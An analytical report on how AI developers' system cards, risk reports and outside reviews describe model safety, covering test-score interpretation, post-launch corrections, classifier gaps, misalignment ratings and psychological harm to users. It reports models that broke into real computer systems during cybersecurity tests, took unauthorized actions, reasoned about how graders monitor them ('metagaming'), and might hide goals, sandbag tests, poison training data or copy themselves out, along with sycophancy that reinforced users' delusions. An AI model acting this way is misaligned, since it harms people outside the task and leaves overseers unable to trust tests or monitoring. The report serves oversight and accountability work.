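| Meta: Llama 4 model card, April 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks | No dedicated tests | Red teaming, separate filtering programs |

Even long documents can omit an important danger. Anthropic's risk reports don't treat cyberattacks as one of their main catastrophic threats, although the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could be used to attack other people's software. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but he thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

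Safety documents cover bias and privacy unevenly. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for political bias and social stereotypes, and xAI tested Grok 4 for political bias. OpenAI states that it filtered Astra's training data to reduce personal information, but this doesn't show how often the model reveals someone's private details.

Outside testing is now common at the leading companies. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organizations it has worked with. But a list of testers shows only that they had some access. How long they had and which versions they saw matter more, as the short schedules for Astra showed.

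Readers usually have to look elsewhere for information about problems after launch. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors, among others. Only one case involved a Mythos-class model. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report doesn't show how common misuse is.

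The reasons developers give for releasing models mostly concern catastrophic risk. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its critical capability levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable existing model. None of these reasons shows that the benefits of a release outweigh its ordinary harms.

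Anthropic offered a broader justification in its February *Risk Report* (2026), arguing that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. This argument covers the whole company and would support almost any release that kept it competitive, so readers can't use it to judge whether Anthropic should have delayed a particular model.

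### How to read a test score

Astra's system card shows why a reported error rate of, say, 10% on harmful requests usually does not mean that one answer in ten is harmful.

OpenAI's main test of how its models handle sensitive requests is a set of conversations called the Production Benchmarks. They represent difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. It introduced them because models were scoring close to the maximum on an easier test. A model's score on the Production Benchmarks is the share of cases where its answers and actions stay within OpenAI's policies.

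To estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, a reader needs to know both its error rate on the test and how common such difficult conversations are. If one conversation in 10,000 is as difficult as those in the test, and the model fails in 10% of these difficult conversations, it fails in one conversation in 100,000. That is far below the 10% in the table, but it still means many failures a day for a widely used chatbot.

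Even then, the result would be a rate of policy violations, not a rate of harm. OpenAI runs the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that apply in public use, so some of the bad answers would never reach anyone. Others would reach users but harm nobody. An answer that complies with OpenAI's policies can also do harm if the policies are too permissive.

A test built from older models' failures also tends to exaggerate a new model's improvement. Two models might each fail 5% of questions, but mostly different ones. On a test made entirely from the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 95%, although they are equally good overall. The effect is probably much smaller for OpenAI's test, which drew on several models' failures, but a higher score on such a test is still weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

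Comparing scores from different cards is riskier still. OpenAI changes its policies, its datasets and the programs that grade the answers, and advises readers not to treat older cards' scores as directly comparable. A new card's figures for an older model may also come from a later version than the one OpenAI first released. A model that scores 92% in its own card could therefore be safer than a predecessor that scored 95% in an earlier card. It is better to compare two models in the same table.

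OpenAI also retires tests that have become too easy. It dropped two older tests of whether models resist instructions hidden in outside material from Astra's card because recent models had nearly perfect scores. This makes sense, but it makes progress harder to follow over several years.

Two results about hidden instructions can appear to conflict even in the same card. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which means the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time. The rates differ partly because OpenAI averaged over single queries, while Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

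A better score doesn't always mean a lower risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest risk from misalignment. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as high.

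### Corrections after launch

OpenAI changed Astra's system card on three dates in September, all after the launch. The changes on September 9 affected what readers could conclude about the model's alignment. OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how its hacking trap related to both the training and the Hugging Face incident. It also added that observing no failures did not establish that Astra would behave reliably in other settings. On September 22, OpenAI corrected the health scores.

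OpenAI also removed a chart about "metagaming," which is when a model reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it. The original section had not made clear enough that OpenAI measured only the metagaming a model wrote down. A model that left this out of its written reasoning would have looked better on the measure. This limitation was important to explain because Astra's reasoning revealed much less than its predecessor's.

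Later in September, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests. Astra's card now lists the model's original scores in the main text and its scores on the updated tests in an appendix. Readers need the appendix scores to compare Astra with GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the card that month.

Even a small correction to a safety document can change what a developer has promised. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company changed a score from 70.7% to 70.6%, which hardly matters. On the same day, it revised a promise to publish sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. It changed the phrase to "all future frontier models" to match the wording of its original commitment, and so reduced the number of models the promise covered.

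Anthropic made a more serious clarification to its alignment report on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it. The first version gave the impression that testers had attacked the company's whole monitoring system. Anthropic then explained that they had attacked only one key component. An attacker might get past the other parts, so the first version could have made readers too confident in the monitoring.

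### An eleven-month gap in biological safeguards

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the period up to July 15, contained the largest correction. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible." The protections it listed included classifiers that blocked dangerous answers and manual vetting of users who were exempt from the classifiers.

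Those classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

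The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped Anthropic from recording traffic the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic therefore had no records of that traffic for its usual review process and had to go back to the raw conversations.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors and other users of the platforms wrote during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

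The search makes large-scale misuse unlikely, but it could have missed misuse by someone hired as a red teamer. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough to misuse its models. That person's conversations would look like red teaming. If one in twenty of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest amount of work for a company of Anthropic's size.

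Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low." This was the right decision because the original rating depended on protections that were missing for 50,000 people, and the apparent absence of harm doesn't make that rating accurate. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown.

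In April, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, ran without its biological classifiers for about two of the weeks in which the access remained open. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The quick response is reassuring about Anthropic's staff but not about its monitoring, since the company learned of the problem only through the tip.

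Readers who compare the two reports also have to check whether definitions have changed. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new chemical or biological weapons. In May, it changed its threshold from a model that could "significantly help" these groups to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. By August, it thought its models might give such groups significant help, but it reported that they had not reached the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to argue that they fell short.

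Anthropic said the new threshold better tracks the danger that concerns it, which may be true. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He no longer takes companies' thresholds literally. He expects companies to change a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one.

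### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

In the same report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low," although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low," according to The Next Web. It chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain.

Those arguments rely heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring that the company uses to judge them. The lack of evidence for a dangerous hidden goal is reassuring only if this claim is true, because a model with strong covert capabilities could have such a goal without leaving evidence of it.

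If Anthropic initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and its tests would catch 90% of such models, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.1%. If the tests would catch only 20%, it only falls to about 0.8%. The evidence that models can't hide such goals well also comes mostly from tests, and a model that was good at hiding might deliberately do badly on them. Mowshowitz still thinks that claim is probably true for now, but he doubts the value of this evidence.

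Mowshowitz also criticizes the report for focusing narrowly on intentional harm. Anthropic examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself outside the company, but excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A model that carelessly damages a training system could do much the same harm as one that does so on purpose. He agrees with the "low" rating, mainly because so much about the models remains uncertain.

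Anthropic asked a copy of Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The 24-minute review called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides of the rating change. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but didn't have time to address them fully before publishing the report. The review can't count as independent because Mythos 5 was one of the models the report covered, but it gave the public information that Anthropic had left out.

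### A safety finding based on 16 employees

Anthropic's February report also rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low." Models had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the rating in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish it.

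The most important question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

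Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it had received only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only on the alarming answers can still bias a survey, because mistakes in the other direction stay uncorrected.

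METR had other reasons to doubt the survey. The survey's introduction told employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, so they knew their answers could affect that decision. People are also poor judges of how AI affects their work. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

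The survey's question was also too narrow, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher. For example, it could run all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR thought such a speedup could create much of the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR accepted the rating mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. That public use came after Anthropic released the model in February, so it can support the rating in hindsight but can't show that the company had good enough evidence at the time.

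Anthropic gave METR much more information for the next round, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But the better access led METR to a more specific disagreement. It thought the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

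### Late and missing documents

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card until April 16, so readers had no card to evaluate for about three weeks. The card's first version was six pages long and had little detail about tests for dangerous abilities. Google had called the March version of the model experimental, but that was a weak reason to delay the results, because users could still do helpful or harmful things with it.

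xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after an existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI for releasing the new model without a system card. The company published one on August 20, six weeks after the launch.

OpenAI has also published system cards late, most notably the one for GPT-4o, which came twelve weeks after the model. In April 2025, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI made that judgment itself, and without a card outsiders had little evidence to question it, though the company may have been right about the model's abilities.

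By November 2025, Google and xAI had improved their safety reporting. Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI published a model card when it launched Grok 4.1. Under California's SB 53, a six-week wait like Grok 4's could now lead to a penalty. The law can make a company publish on time, but outsiders may still have little to check if the document lacks detail.

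### Independent scores for safety and transparency

Two indices from December 2025 compare developers' practices. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Outside experts review the evidence and assign grades. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them.

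| Developer | AI Safety Index | Transparency index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google | C | 41 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| xAI | D | 14 |

The transparency score measures disclosure, so a company can earn points for revealing any practice, good or bad. One indicator covers how a developer obtains its training data and lists six methods, such as crawling the web or licensing data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic uses five of them. This information helps outsiders understand the model but doesn't show how safe it is. IBM, which isn't a frontier developer, scored highest of the 13 companies, at 95.

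The average score on Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new questions and newly added companies, including xAI, so comparing the two years requires the same caution as comparing two system cards. An average of 40 is still low.

The safety index depends more on the judgment of its panel. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same grade, and no company did better than a D on planning for existential risks. Both indices came out before Astra, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's first risk report under its new policy, so they are a better guide to what the companies did in 2025 than to what they do now.

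### What outside reviewers can check

Someone with access to a company's records can find problems that no index would detect. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling material for METR in August discovered that the search had missed a group of records, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

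The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic still didn't know about it when it released that model or when it wrote its February risk report. The prospect of an outside review helped uncover the mistake, which the company's own search had missed.

A system card can identify a fault correctly without preventing the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two tendencies in its models that the company had described in earlier system cards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5. Neither Anthropic nor its testers had set up the tests so that the problem couldn't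 affect real people.

Reviewers also need the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review of the February report and over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the August report using only an internal copy. Anthropic removed nothing from either review, and METR kept its criticisms. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, and if a company did block a review, the public might not find out. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

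Timing limits how much these reviews can affect a release. METR (2026) published its review of the February report on May 8, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. A company can publish a risk report and its reviews together, as Anthropic did in October 2025 when it released a pilot report on sabotage risk with an internal review and one from METR. Anthropic largely agreed with the reviewers and published without settling every disagreement.

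In its August report, Anthropic fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude thought the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. When the report appeared, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. A reviewer with access to the unredacted text could at least tell the public whether the incident supports the "low" rating.

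## Whether psychological harm to users counts in release decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic now test for some kinds of psychological harm to individual users, such as reinforced delusions, but it is much less clear that a bad result would stop a release.

### Where the rules place these harms

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a dangerous ability only if the risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. The table applies these criteria to reinforced delusions and dependence on a chatbot. The judgments in the last column are not OpenAI's.

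| Criterion | What it requires | Reinforced delusions and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably met, since a model can confirm a false belief for months until the user acts on it |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly met, since OpenAI can grade a model's answers but not yet their effect on users |
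| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible if separate cases count together, but unproven |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Arguable, since delusions are old but a tireless companion for hundreds of millions of people is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Mostly not met, since the harm builds slowly and the company can change the model, although a suicide is irreversible |

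The last criterion excludes these harms most clearly. It is a sensible way to choose which dangers a company must prepare for in advance, because a slow and repairable harm leaves time to respond, but the company has to notice the harm and be willing to act. Users with delusions rarely complain, and the return of GPT-4o in August 2025 showed that users' dependence on a model can make it harder for a company to address that dependence.

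Psychological harm to users could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts people killed or gravely injured. Unlike California's law on catastrophic risk, the definition doesn't require a single incident, so thousands of separate deaths could qualify if someone could show that a model had caused them. Psychological harm isn't among the five research categories that OpenAI's framework lists for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria.

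Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked a related ability, persuasion. It dropped the category ten days before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. OpenAI said it would handle these risks through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also planned to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities," including their effects on emotional well-being. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or leave it to its ordinary guidelines.

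Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI had tested how persuasive the model was on political topics, but a sycophantic chatbot strengthens what users already believe and doesn't need to change their minds.

Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks, so harm to individual users falls under its usage rules and ordinary model testing. Google DeepMind comes closest to including such harm. Its threshold for harmful manipulation describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This could cover a model that talks many people out of medical treatment. It applies less well to a chatbot that agrees with a user's existing delusion, because a test that compares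 beliefs before and after a conversation might find no change.

### Tests that arrived after the model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no test for how the model treated people with delusions or an unhealthy attachment to it. By October, the company had built two. The mental-health test uses conversations where the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional-reliance test checks for answers that encourage unhealthy dependence or attachment.

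OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on both tests for the August version of ChatGPT's default model and for an update released on October 3. The August version scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the update scored 0.926 and 0.976. The August version therefore broke OpenAI's policies in about 73% of the difficult mental-health conversations, compared with about 7% for the update.

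OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates the improvement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's found a smaller gain, with 39% fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations about mental health and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. This doesn't contradict the test results, which used the August model as the baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score such answers.

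| Model | Date of the scores | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | October 2025 | 0.273 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | October 2025 | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | November 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | November 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
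| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | August 2026 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August 2026 | 0.981 | 0.961 |

Only scores from the same date are comparable. The August 2025 model's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688 in a month, presumably because OpenAI changed the test or the grading.

OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its earlier chat model. Compared with the model it replaced, its failure rate more than doubled on the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on the emotional reliance test, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) called each of these a "slight regression." GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, improved on mental health but scored only 0.684.

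By August 2026, OpenAI was using a harder test. A program plays a difficult user and reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation can go differently. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. The test better imitates the long conversations in which GPT-4o did badly.

That month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) also reported the company's first scores for users under 18. On difficult conversations about eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808, up from 0.635 for the previous ChatGPT model, but it still failed in almost one case in five. On emotional reliance among teenagers, it scored 0.921, down from 0.937, a difference that was not statistically significant.

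OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in all six under-18 categories. The largest under-18 gains were on eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. The improvement on self-harm may partly reverse an earlier decline, because GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse on self-harm than the model it replaced in ChatGPT.

### Whether a bad score can stop a launch

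OpenAI added the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests to its standard safety testing in October 2025. Six months earlier, after the sycophantic update, it had promised to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch. But its system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 and Astra set no minimum score for either test. The "blocking" evaluation OpenAI describes for Astra is the alignment check before employees could use the model.

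OpenAI has released models even when their results got worse. It released GPT-5.1 Instant despite the lower scores and said it would keep investigating. In August 2026, it released GPT-5.6 Sol with what it called a statistically significant regression on self-harm. The share of replies that complied with its policies had fallen from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke them had tripled.

A small violation rate per reply adds up over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking the policy, about 65% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one violation, compared with 29% at the earlier rate. The real figures are probably lower, because violations tend to cluster in the same conversations and the simulated users were deliberately difficult.

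OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable answers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with live users, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. This looks a little like April 2025, when OpenAI gave more weight to good results from live users than to testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The evidence was better this time because OpenAI counted undesirable answers instead of measuring how much people liked the model.

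However, live tests are weak at detecting increases in rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer about self-harm once in 100,000 conversations, and the company tests its successor in a million. The company should expect about ten such answers if the successor is no worse and 15 if it fails 50% more often, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it warned that its early live measurements of GPT-5.1 had wide error bars. A live test that finds no increase is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a clear decline on a harder test.

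In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. There is no comparable public case of a mental health or emotional reliance score stopping a launch. OpenAI considers these scores in its review and makes later repairs in response to them, but the available evidence doesn't show that they can block a release.

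Other developers publish less specific results than OpenAI, which is partly why OpenAI's failures are easier to find. Anthropic tests how its models respond to users at risk of suicide, and it uses automated audits to check for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. In late 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of difficult multi-turn conversations about self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro compared the model with its predecessor on broad measures of content safety but gave no separate scores for delusions or dependence.

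### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one group.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Over 1 Million People a Week Discuss Suicide With ChatGPT*, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. By February 2026, it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, the 560,000 would have grown to at least 630,000.

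These numbers are uncertain because the conditions are rare and detection is imperfect. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The software could also miss many people who hide their symptoms or never mention them.

The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, roughly 2.7 million of them would have it even without using a chatbot.

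OpenAI estimated how many people could be affected, 560,000, but not how often the model makes them better or worse, which is what matters for a release decision. If the model worsened the condition of 1% of them, 5,600 people would be harmed. If it persuaded 2% to seek help, 11,200 would benefit.

### What studies show about cause

Several trials have tested how chatbots affect people, though none of them fully answers the question a developer faces before a launch.

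The largest early trial was a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice modes, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Talking about personal subjects made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation but tended to reduce their emotional dependence. People using the voice modes at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those using text, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

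In late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in Britain reported trials with 3,532 people in which they adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Models that sought one moderately produced the most attachment. Over a month, the conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health. This is close to the evidence a developer needs, because the researchers measured how changing the model's personality affected people.

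A Stanford team led by Myra Cheng ran two experiments on flattery with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic model made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The experiments concerned ordinary quarrels and brief conversations, so they don't show that flattery causes delusions.

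Chatbots can also improve users' mental health. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, and their symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average. But Therabot was designed for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence of how a general chatbot affects someone using it alone.

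Clinical records provide evidence about more serious illness. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots may have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening delusions. This number is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because a case could appear only if a patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The records also can't show what would have happened to these patients without the chatbot.

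OpenAI is in a better position than any university to find out whether a new version of its model makes psychosis or mania more common among users. In its A/B tests, it could compare how many people in each group later show signs of either. To reliably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.077%, it would need roughly 2.3 million people in each group, together about 0.5% of its users. This would show whether the new version was worse than the old one, but not whether people would be better off using neither.

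### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Concern about psychological harm more clearly affected OpenAI's decision about a planned ChatGPT feature. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He said the company had mitigated serious mental health issues and could relax some restrictions.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council on well-being and AI about its plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach."

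OpenAI continued working on adult mode despite the warnings. Its age checks at one point misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

OpenAI twice delayed the launch of an adult content option for ChatGPT, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from staff, investors and advisors. In September, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

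The advisers' concerns evidently mattered, but nothing shows they would have been enough without the investors. OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere and had shut down its video app, Sora, the same week. The council could advise against the feature but had no power to stop it, much as the testers who doubted GPT-4o's April update could not stop its launch.

### Lawsuits and laws on companion chatbots

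By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, injury or death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Of these, 37 came from victims of one school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter and that OpenAI should have warned the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had considered alerting them months earlier but only closed the shooter's account, and that the shooter opened another.

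State governments have also begun to sue. Kentucky's case against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

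On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. The suits allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't represent eight independent investigations.

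OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all of the states' allegations may concern events before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said the teen version posed an "unacceptable risk" to children and some of its safeguards did not work as intended. OpenAI's under-18 tests can't settle that dispute, because a model may score well on them while the age checks or parental alerts around it fail.

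The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If the states won on both points, consumer protection law would cover both psychological harm and catastrophic risk, which neither OpenAI's framework nor California's law on frontier models does.

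These cases could affect releases even before a verdict by making harm to users expensive for developers. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims about teenagers and social media addiction. But lawsuits can also discourage companies from publishing test scores, because plaintiffs can quote them. Adam Raine's family used OpenAI's published scores against it.

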